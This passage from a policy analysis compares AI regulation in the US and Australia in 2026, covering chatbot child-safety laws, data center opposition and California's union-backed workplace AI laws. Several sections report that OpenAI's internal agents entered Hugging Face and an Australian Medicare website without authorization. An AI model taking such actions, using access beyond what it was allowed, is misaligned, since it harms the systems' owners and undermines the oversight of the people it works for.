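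Coal operators and AI companies took opposite views of federal power, but both preferred the level of government less likely to impose strict rules. Coal operators faced the threat of regulation from Washington, while AI companies have mostly faced it from states. In 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to relieve it of state AI laws.

A new federal AI law could also differ from the Coal Act, which added to mine owners' existing duties. If the law required safety frameworks nationwide but preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audits, companies might have fewer binding duties than before. A count of federal statutes would still include it as a response to the breaches.

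The November election left in place the main obstacle to a strong federal law, which is Trump's veto. He remains president until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Casar has already narrowed his aims, though they still go far beyond what Trump has been willing to accept. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a ban on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI.

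### Canberra's review and the planned regulator

As soon as the Australian government made the breach public, Albanese ordered a rapid review, referred the breach to a parliamentary committee on AI, and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed a crime. He also spoke to Altman and told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and for its handling of it. A day later, the government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized in person to the parliamentary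 committee in early October. A week earlier, the Senate subcommittee in Washington had been unable to get Altman to appear.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review with the country's cybersecurity and AI agencies. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* concluded that OpenAI had been cooperative after its first email but that the timing and method of that email were inadequate. It also criticized the government, whose procedures were well designed for attacks by criminals or foreign states but not for recognizing a new kind of incident with no malicious person behind it. As a result, nobody considered the wider implications early on. This matters for debates about reporting rules because OpenAI's message sat unread for a day and a half and then took more than a week to reach policymakers.

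The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all on November 10. Some need no new law, such as exchanging staff with AI companies and sharing information faster between agencies. Accepting the more forceful ones commits the government to very little, because they are only recommendations to consider new measures. The third recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including cases where a model misbehaves without hacking anyone. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that another is to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

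One option under consideration is a "failure to prevent" offense, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Australia has used this kind of offense against foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any executive wanted the bribe paid. A similar offense for AI would avoid the problem of intent that Ohm described to the American senators. Unlike strict liability, it would also reward companies that had taken sensible precautions.

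On the day Albanese accepted the review's recommendations, he went further and announced legislation that would set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government of incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on those that didn't comply.

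The reference to development matters because the model that entered the Medicare website was an internal one, and a law that applied only to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it. Such a duty may be difficult to enforce against a company that trains its models in another country. Australia can fine the company's local business or restrict its sales, but an Australian inspector can't walk into a data center in Texas the way a mine inspector walks into a mine.

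None of this is binding yet. The government plans to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027 and still has to decide the penalties, which companies count as frontier developers, and how quickly they must report. Labor, Albanese's party, has a large majority in the lower house but needs votes from other parties in the Senate. AAP's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes a government trying to punish poor safety without scaring off investment, and that tension could weaken the bill. The government has already retreated once on AI rules. In 2024 it consulted on ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but by the end of 2025 it had set them aside in favor of existing laws.

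| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, in force from January 1, 2027 | Not until then |
| White House accord | Signed, first deadline December 31 | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in Congress | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | No |
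| Australian frontier AI standards and regulator | Announced, legislation planned for 2027 | No |

### Why Australia promised more

The simplest explanation is that the Australian government was itself a victim. The timing supports this explanation. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Australia had the same prime minister, governing party and small AI industry as it did in November. Albanese announced the review and the regulator only after he learned that an agent had entered one of his government's websites. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also describes the regulator as a response to the Medicare breach. Australia's response resembles, on a vastly smaller scale, the treaty on warning neighbors that followed Chernobyl. Australia's loudest complaint was also about late notice, and it now plans to require rapid notification,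 among other duties.

But the government already had a plan that the breach could speed up or reshape. In mid-July, two months before OpenAI's email, Albanese had announced an Office of AI and a set of national standards. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) lists the plan's concerns as copyright, education, the workforce and energy, and Gupta (2026), in *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*, also emphasizes artists and data centers. By November the government was talking about independent evaluation of frontier models. The breach probably explains much of that shift in content, but it doesn't explain why Australia was already preparing to legislate.

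Washington also had several proposals ready, so having one can't fully explain why the two governments responded differently. Washington lacked a leader who wanted one of them. Australia's prime minister proposed the law, and his party controls the chamber that will vote on it first. The US president opposed binding rules, and his party's leaders in Congress were unwilling to defy him, even though some of its members, including Hawley and Moran, wanted to act. The miners had a similar problem with Congress after the Centralia explosion in 1947.

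The nationality of the company and the size of the industry probably affected what those leaders wanted. Most of the cost of an Australian rule would fall on American companies, whose shareholders and employees mostly don't vote in Australia. American politicians have a large industry and a lead over China to protect, as the Senate hearing showed. But a large industry doesn't rule out binding rules, since California has more frontier AI companies than anywhere else in the world and passed SB 53 before either breach. A small industry also has drawbacks, because a company can more easily afford to leave a minor market. PM&C recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to gain more leverage over them. If that succeeds, Australia will also have a domestic industry with jobs to defend and reasons to lobby.

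Almost all of these factors favored regulation in Australia and most worked against it in Washington, so two cases can't show how much each contributed. An organized constituency explains little in either country. The people pressing for rules were mainly legislators, researchers and a few nonprofit lawyers, and nobody could halt OpenAI's work to force concessions. The lack of such a constituency may matter more in 2027 than it did in 2026. Albanese could announce a regulator while the breach was still in the news, but parliament will decide on the regulator's powers a year or more after the breach, with no injured Australians to keep public attention on the issue.

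## Bereaved parents and data center neighbors

By the time of the OpenAI breaches, two groups outside the AI industry had organized around AI. Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have won state laws on how chatbots must treat young people. People who live near proposed data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, have won local bans and a statewide pause. Neither group needed a mass-casualty disaster to win these measures, though it is less clear that their success makes rules on catastrophic risk more likely.

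### From a lawsuit to SB 243

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed its technology. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualized relationship, and that the company had released a dangerous product to children. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech under the First Amendment.

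Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from the San Diego area, introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August, as the bill approached its final votes, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

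Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in September before a Senate subcommittee on crime, which Josh Hawley also chaired. California's legislature had passed SB 243 a few days earlier, with only four votes against, so their testimony can't explain why the bill passed. The testimony may have made a veto harder. Governor Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026.

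SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which respond like a person and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots don't count. The companies that run companion chatbots have these duties:

- They must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- They must publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
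- When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. They must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
- From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to a crisis service.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A family therefore doesn't have to persuade an official to act, but it still has to show that the company broke the law and that the violation caused the injury.

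Legislators had weakened SB 243 before passing it. They removed outside audits and a limit on reward features that keep users coming back, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support. The duties toward minors also depend on whether a company knows a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages may avoid some of them. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He said the bill might amount to a total ban on minors using these chatbots. Newsom thus treated the parents much as he had treated the supporters of SB 1047, accepting disclosure and safety plans but rejecting a ban on risky products.

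### Later chatbot measures

New York passed a shorter companion chatbot law before California did, as part of its budget in May 2025, and that law took effect in November. In 2026, Washington and Oregon passed their own laws, due to take effect in January 2027, and Newsom signed further chatbot bills.

Congress has been slower. In October 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Almost a year later, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

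Companies changed some of their products before any federal law required it. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it meant no jury or appeals court would decide how far a chatbot company is liable for a user's death.

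### Why a few deaths were enough

The parents had unusually good evidence. A parent can read the transcript of what a chatbot told a child, and knows which company built the chatbot. People harmed by a biased hiring model, by contrast, may never learn that a model was involved. The transcripts gave legislators something specific to forbid, although they don't settle what caused a suicide, which usually has several causes.

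Lawsuits also kept the issue in the news. Attention fades after a single mine explosion, but each new family that sued over a chatbot brought another round of coverage, with a new name and new transcripts. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on a single day. Lawyers who take a share of any award can also pay for cases that families could not afford, which partly solves the cost problem Olson described. Bereaved parents also have reasons to campaign that are unrelated to their small share of the benefits.

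The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will give generously to save one named child but resist a small tax that would prevent many anonymous deaths. This tendency may have helped the parents, though Lee and Feeley's 2016 review of experiments found a real but very small effect. The statistics on chatbots were alarming too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million users. But it published that figure two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, so the individual cases had already influenced the law.

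Groups that had spent years campaigning about social media were also ready to help the parents, and one remedy, a break reminder, costs a company very little. Critics had called the harms SB 1047 addressed hypothetical, but they could not make that objection here because a 14-year-old had died.

Padilla's SB 243 is good evidence that a binding rule doesn't need a mass-casualty event, but it came after a death, so it doesn't show that a rule can pass without victims. The approach that worked for the parents is also largely unavailable to people worried about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because nobody can yet sue over it.

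### What data center neighbors object to

The neighbors object to the buildings, and their complaints have little to do with what the models inside can do. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters worry about demand for water and electricity, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Residents are also angry about pollution, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, credits Black environmental organizers with fighting the projects for years before the issue became popular.

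People who live too far from a data center to hear its generators may still object to its effect on their electricity bills. A large data center may need new power lines, substations and generating plants. If regulators let the utility recover the cost from all its customers, everyone's rates rise. A $500 million upgrade spread over a million households would cost each of them $500. But if the data center pays for the upgrade and a fair share of the existing grid, it can lower other customers' bills, because the utility's fixed costs are spread over more sales. Whether neighbors lose money therefore depends heavily on state regulators' rules.

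Polls show broad opposition to data centers. McGuireWoods (2026), a law firm that advises developers, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their communities. In Ohio, which has more than 200 data centers, Trapnell reports that 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new ones. People often oppose a large building near their homes while accepting it elsewhere, so the Gallup figure is weak evidence of support for a national limit. The Ohio result is better evidence because the question covered the whole state.

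### Local bans and the November 2026 ballot measures

Aton found in *Coming to a county near you* (2026) that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction. McGuireWoods counts more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions. It also repeats an estimate that opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects, but that figure first appeared in 2025 and is probably too low now.

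On November 3, voters in 10 states took the restrictive side on 40 of 41 local data center measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers completely | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some data centers, such as large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
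| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| State opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| State support, without legal force | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezone land or otherwise clear the way for development | 6 | Defeated |
| Require a review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

Just over half the measures were in Ohio, where several towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Voters had also chosen limits in all six local votes earlier in the year. These results overstate national opposition to data centers, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is planned and opponents have already organized. They still show that opponents can win, and 32 of the 41 measures were more than statements of opinion.

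Opposition to data centers mattered in larger races too. Campaigns ran hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television advertisements featuring data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that three newly elected Democratic governors had promised to reexamine data center expansion. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks the opposition, found in a preliminary count that 78 percent of the winning congressional candidates supported some regulation or restriction, but only 16 percent supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government (*Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026).

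Neighbors control the permission companies need to build data centers, though they can't halt production the way miners could. A town can refuse permission before anyone has been seriously injured, and the developer has to respond. This power is limited because the developer can usually go to another town.

### State moratoriums

A statewide pause is harder to escape than a local one. Legislators have introduced one in at least 15 states. Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first, an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers, and in November voters in three places in the state approved six-month local pauses.

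On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered state officials to issue no new permits for data centers above 50 megawatts for up to a year while they study the effects on the grid, water and air. Brown (2026), in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*, reports that the state will also work on making data centers pay more for their energy or supply their own. The legislature had passed a broader pause in June, which covered data centers above 20 megawatts, according to a survey of such laws by the North Dakota Legislature (2026).

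Texas also halted new grid connections for data centers until its grid operator completes an audit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). That matters more to the industry than a small-town ban, because a developer can't easily get around a grid operator.

Hochul's record allows a rough comparison of the influence of AI specialists and data center neighbors in New York. She insisted on removing the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models, and seven months later she paused construction of the largest data centers for a year. A temporary pause is easier to grant than a permanent ban, but she was facing voters that November, and far more of them pay electricity bills than follow frontier AI.

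### The 417–3 vote

On September 16, 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, with only three progressive Democrats opposed. House leaders used the same expedited procedure under which the Byrd mine safety bill had failed in 2010. Republicans in close races had pushed their leaders to hold the vote, Portuondo and Davidson (2026) report in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*.

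The bill was easy to support because it required little. State regulators would have to consider a standard under which data centers and other very large customers pay for the grid upgrades they cause, but they would have two years to decide and could reject it. The bill would impose no duty on data centers themselves. Analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) said it would "largely reinforce" a change that states had already begun. Even so, the data center industry had opposed late changes to the text in July, according to *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026).

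The Senate blocked the bill on September 30, when a 57 to 43 vote to take it up fell three short of the 60 needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, calling the bill "toothless" and demanding a law that makes data centers cover their costs. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election. Both explanations could be true. Despite the nearly unanimous House vote, Congress had given the neighbors nothing binding by the November election.

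### Coalition or concession

Advocates of frontier AI rules lack members and votes, and bereaved parents and data center neighbors could supply both. There are signs of such a coalition. Parents' and children's groups supported SB 53. Hawley and Blumenthal, who sponsored the GUARD Act, also want federal testing of the most advanced models. Bernie Sanders called for a national pause on data centers in December 2025, nine months before he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The black lung movement is an encouraging precedent because miners angry about a slow disease helped strengthen a law that also dealt with explosions.

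But the groups want different things. A neighbor may be content if the data center pays its own power bill or is built in another county, and a parent may be content if chatbots refuse to talk to children about suicide. None of these changes would have stopped OpenAI's agents from entering Hugging Face. A shortage of data centers could slow AI development, but it would not require anyone to test a model or report an incident. A coalition could also struggle to keep both labor and the neighbors, because the building trades unions want the construction jobs.

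Legislators can therefore satisfy each group with a small concession and leave frontier AI unregulated. In September 2026 the House voted on power bills while wider AI regulation stalled, which fits this view. But California adopted SB 243, a law for parents, within two weeks of SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, so the first kind of law doesn't have to displace the second. The Senate vote also shows that a concession can be too weak to settle an issue, although the stronger rule that Democrats demanded in its place was also about electricity costs.

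The dispute over preemption is the best test so far. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 threatened protections for children as well as other state AI laws. Before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise on the ban, partly because she thought it would expose children to harm. Concern for children helped save the states' power to pass frontier AI laws. In his order that December, President Trump said the preemption bill he wanted should spare state laws on child safety and most state rules on data center infrastructure, but he made no such exception for laws like SB 53. If Congress follows that plan, parents and neighbors will keep most of what they have won and have much less reason to defend other state AI laws.

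## Unions and AI: California's 2026 workplace laws and a divided labor movement

Unions have the members and votes that advocates of frontier AI rules lack. On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed several union-sponsored bills that limit how California employers can use AI to dismiss, monitor or replace workers. No disaster prompted the bills. But American unions have not made catastrophic risk a priority, and they disagree about whether to resist the AI industry's growth.

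### SB 947 and dismissal by software

SB 947, by state senator Jerry McNerney, regulates "automated decision systems", which are programs that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment. An employer might use one to flag a warehouse worker as too slow. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) sets out its main rules for public and private employers:

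- They may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, for example by looking at the employee's work or interviewing witnesses. If the reviewer can't confirm the result, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.
- They must tell the employee in writing that they relied primarily on the system and, on request, describe the employee's own data that it used.
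- They may not use a system to infer characteristics such as race or disability, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights.

The state labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Once they show that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. This helps because employees seldom know how a decision was made.

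The fine is only $500 per violation. If a manager's time costs $100 an hour, the fine equals the cost of five hours of checking, so an employer that doesn't expect to get caught might save money by skipping the review. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which could cost a persistent offender much more. The review may also be weak, because the law lets the reviewer rely on the same data the system used, so errors in that data could go unnoticed.

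### From SB 7 to SB 947

McNerney's earlier bill, SB 7, passed the legislature in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it that October. It would have required employers to notify workers in advance about their use of such systems. State senator Steven Choi, who asked for a veto, pointed out that the bill also covered independent contractors (2025). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Newsom's objections included the bill's "unfocused notification" requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto and said business leaders were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach" (CalChamber 2025).

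McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947, which required notice only after an employer had used a system against someone. The Chamber opposed that bill too, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. Legislators cut it back further over the summer. The table compares the law with the June draft described in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026).

| | June 2026 draft | Law as signed |
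|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Human review | Independent investigation | Corroboration |
| Access to data | Copy of the past 12 months | Description |
| Predicting workers' behavior to make employment decisions | Banned | No general ban |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed |
| Using personal data to set pay | Banned unless the employer can justify it | No specific limit |
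| Workers' right to sue | Yes | No |
| Fine per violation | $500 | $500 |

The loss of coverage for contractors is especially important. One of McNerney's examples of harm was an Uber Eats driver whom the company suspended because of biased facial recognition software. The final law would not help a California driver in that position, because drivers for such apps are generally independent contractors. Uber opposed the bill. The exemption for small mines left a similar gap in the 1952 mining law.

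Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said SB 947 "should be a stronger bill", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). She still supported it because it would stop an algorithm from firing someone without human oversight.

### Layoffs, surveillance and health care

The other bills went through similar compromises. SB 951 originally required employers to give workers at least 90 days' notice before technology displaced any of them. The final version adds information about AI to the notices that California already requires before mass layoffs, relocations and closures, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The added requirement applies only when AI or other automation is wholly or substantially the cause. An employer that replaces people a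 few at a time may never have to file such a notice. The law also directs the state to study AI's effects on hiring and the workforce, which could support a stronger rule later.

AB 1883 bars employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. HR Dive reports that employers can still use other monitoring tools and that the bill allows some uses for safety. Hospitals opposed it, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that an amendment removed workers' right to sue. AB 1331 bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms. An earlier version would also have covered workers' homes and vehicles.

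AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions when they use AI. Earlier in September, Newsom had signed bills to stop California State University from replacing faculty with AI and to require that public school employees be human, as the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) announced.

The governor vetoed two health care bills that unions wanted. One of them would have shielded nurses from retaliation if they objected to a hospital's use of AI as unsafe. According to Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, he also vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. These bills would have given workers and their unions more power to raise concerns before anything went wrong,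 much as safety committees did in unionized coal mines.

### How the unions won without a disaster

The case for SB 947 rested on individual mistakes and surveys. A faulty system locked a software developer out of his workplace, and he lost three weeks' pay before the company corrected it. The labor federation also cited injuries at Amazon warehouses that used algorithms to set work quotas. No single event drew the whole state's attention to these harms.

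OpenAI's agents were in the news when Newsom signed the bills, and public alarm may have made a veto less attractive. That alarm can't explain the bills' origins, because SB 7 had passed the legislature about nine months before the first breach. Even after the breaches, a Pew poll found that job loss was the most common reason Americans gave for worrying about AI.

The bills had an organized constituency from the start. The federation sponsored SB 947 and represents 1,300 unions with 2.3 million members, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). The federation says the Teamsters were a joint sponsor. By June, 31 organizations had registered support, most of them unions or labor councils. Encode and the Center for AI Safety, which had campaigned for frontier AI bills, were not among them.

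About 50 organizations opposed the bill, including associations of grocers, restaurants, hospitals, farmers, cities and counties. Technology trade groups joined them, but no frontier AI developer was listed under its own name. Employers that use the software would bear most of the cost, while AI companies could keep selling it.

The unions had political leverage over Newsom because he is expected to run for president in 2028, and they didn't strike for these laws. In February 2026, leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main national federation of unions, joined state union leaders in telling him that his record on AI would affect their support. Khari Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list. An AFL-CIO spokesperson said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

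The threat's effect is hard to judge because, since the veto of SB 7, the unions had begun pressing harder and the new bill, SB 947, required less of employers. Newsom might have signed a bill that narrow in 2025. But the threat at least gave him a reason to resist the many employers who wanted another veto.

A constituency with enough political influence won binding rules without a disaster, though it had to give up many of the stronger provisions. This is evidence against the claim that AI safety rules require a disaster, and it is consistent with the claim that they require an organized constituency. The workplace laws also didn't displace rules on frontier AI. Legislators passed two bills on monitoring advanced models in the same session, and an article reposted by McNerney's office lists the senator as a sponsor of one of them.

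### Data centers divide the unions

Unions agree much less about AI issues outside the workplace. Mills Rodrigo (2026) argues in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that data centers are a main cause of the split. Electricians, plumbers and carpenters often earn high hourly wages but can't count on steady work. In June 2026, private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier. Spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction that month.

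One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of data center work. Construction unions have therefore fought state and national moratoriums on data centers. In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. The next month it announced a labor agreement for building a data center campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle.

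Construction unions probably have more structural power over AI companies than any other part of the labor movement, because nobody can open a data center without electricians. They also have the least reason to use that power to slow the industry, because a strike over AI safety would cost their members wages and might drive the companies to nonunion contractors.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), by contrast, uses money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to run an academy that trains teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Senator Sanders presented a bill for a national moratorium on data center construction, but later said the union did not support one. In September 2026 she said that warnings about rogue AI agents were "no longer the stuff of science fiction" and called for strict rules, according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI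 safety must be the priority’*.

These positions are consistent, since a person can want companies to test their models without wanting to stop construction. Weingarten criticized the companies even though they fund her union, but that money could still make the union more reluctant to start a long campaign against them. Her statement came two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the summer's warning shots may have influenced at least one major union leader.

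The Office and Professional Employees International Union, whose members do the kind of office work that AI can increasingly do, wants unions to jointly oppose data center construction. Its president, Tyler Turner, made that case in the *Guardian* in September in response to Don Slaiman of the Northern Virginia electricians' local. Slaiman had written in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep using services such as online banking and chatbots should support data centers.

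The dispute explains why unions don't lead the opposition to data centers, but it doesn't fully explain why they don't lead a campaign for AI safety. Requiring companies to test models or report incidents would take little or no work away from electricians. California's building trades council supported SB 947, and an ironworkers' council supported SB 53. Construction unions seem willing to accept AI rules that don't stop construction.

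### The AFL-CIO's emphasis on bargaining

Member unions can leave the AFL-CIO and take their dues with them, as several did in 2005, so its leaders have good reason to avoid a fight with the building trades. Mills Rodrigo says the leaders have been reluctant to side with opponents of the data centers.

They have instead concentrated on the workplace, where their members largely agree. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, described the nine California bills as "a floor" to protect workers from the worst abuses of AI. Unions could then negotiate further protections for their members. SB 947 encourages this by letting a union waive the law if its contract protects workers from management by algorithm.

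The Economic Policy Institute's November 2026 brief *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped produce, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them act on this knowledge. It recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make unions easier to form and would penalize employers that retaliate against organizers. Unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and protection against job losses, but only about a tenth of American workers belong to one.

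Sectoral bargaining would extend such protections. American unions usually negotiate with one employer at a time, and an employer that accepts limits on AI may worry that nonunion competitors will undercut it. A sectoral agreement covers every employer in an industry, so none gains an advantage by refusing such limits.

Hollywood already has something close to this, because the Writers Guild negotiates with an alliance of the major studios. In 2023 its members struck for 148 days and won a contract that lets writers refuse to use AI and prevents studios from using it to reduce writers' credit. The strike shows that workers can use structural power to win limits on AI, but those limits concerned their own pay and control over their work.

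Even a national system of sectoral bargaining would probably do little about catastrophic risk. A nurses' union negotiates with hospitals, and a hospital is only a customer of the company that builds the model. The hospital can promise not to let the model's output override a nurse's judgment, but it can't decide how the developer tests the model or guards against its escape. Most of the engineers who could insist on such precautions have no union, and many own stock in the companies they would have to confront.

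Unions and AI safety groups share an interest in opposing federal preemption. President Trump's December 2025 order did not list workplace laws among the state AI laws that Congress should spare. If Congress overrides state AI laws, unions could lose the workplace laws they have just won in California, and supporters of SB 53 could lose that law too.

### Why coal miners' unions campaigned for safety

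Coal miners negotiated with the same companies that exposed them to explosions and dust. A union that already collected dues and organized strikes over wages could use the same money and members to demand safer mines, as the United Mine Workers did in its 1952 wage agreement. Most workers who deal with AI worry instead that an employer will use it to replace them, watch them or take away their discretion. A union can address those problems without making the model itself any safer.

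Olson's argument about collective action helps explain why this matters. A mine safety law mainly benefited miners, many of whom belonged to the union that campaigned for it, whereas a law that prevented an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone. The California federation's 2.3 million members are about 6 percent of the state's residents, so they would receive roughly that share of the benefit to Californians and a much smaller share of the worldwide benefit.

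But SB 947 also helps many people who don't belong to unions, so the size of the group can't be the whole explanation. Unions had a particular interest in the bill because it makes recruiting easier. The Assembly committee noted that some workplace software predicts whether an employee will join a union, and SB 947 forbids employers from using such predictions to punish workers for exercising their rights. A law on testing frontier models offers unions no comparable advantage.

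Unions didn't always act even when their members were in danger. The United Mine Workers' leaders neglected black lung, and miners organized without them because they could see the disease in themselves and their workmates. A worker who uses a chatbot has no such evidence of catastrophic risk, so there is little reason to expect a similar revolt against union leaders who ignore it.

Some jobs come closer to the miners' position. A nurse may have to follow or reject an AI recommendation that could hurt a patient, and a truck driver shares the road with autonomous trucks. A rule that keeps a trained person in control could protect both jobs and safety, but opponents can then dismiss it as a way to preserve jobs. Newsom twice vetoed protections for truckers against autonomous vehicles, and another bill failed in 2025, according to Lassen News' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom*.

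Unions sometimes take up causes that affect their members no more than anyone else. The United Auto Workers helped pay for the first Earth Day in 1970, and Weingarten's call for AI safety rules is a recent example. Still, unions have put less effort into frontier AI rules than into workplace rules. They registered support for SB 53, but they told a likely presidential candidate that their backing could depend on the nine workplace bills.

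## What automation does to workers' political power

In 1950 the United Mine Workers agreed not to resist machines that would replace most of its members. Congress passed the Coal Act nineteen years later, when far fewer miners were at work. This sequence is evidence against the view that automation simply weakens workers. It matters for AI rules because AI may replace many of the people who would otherwise campaign for them.

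### The bargain of 1950

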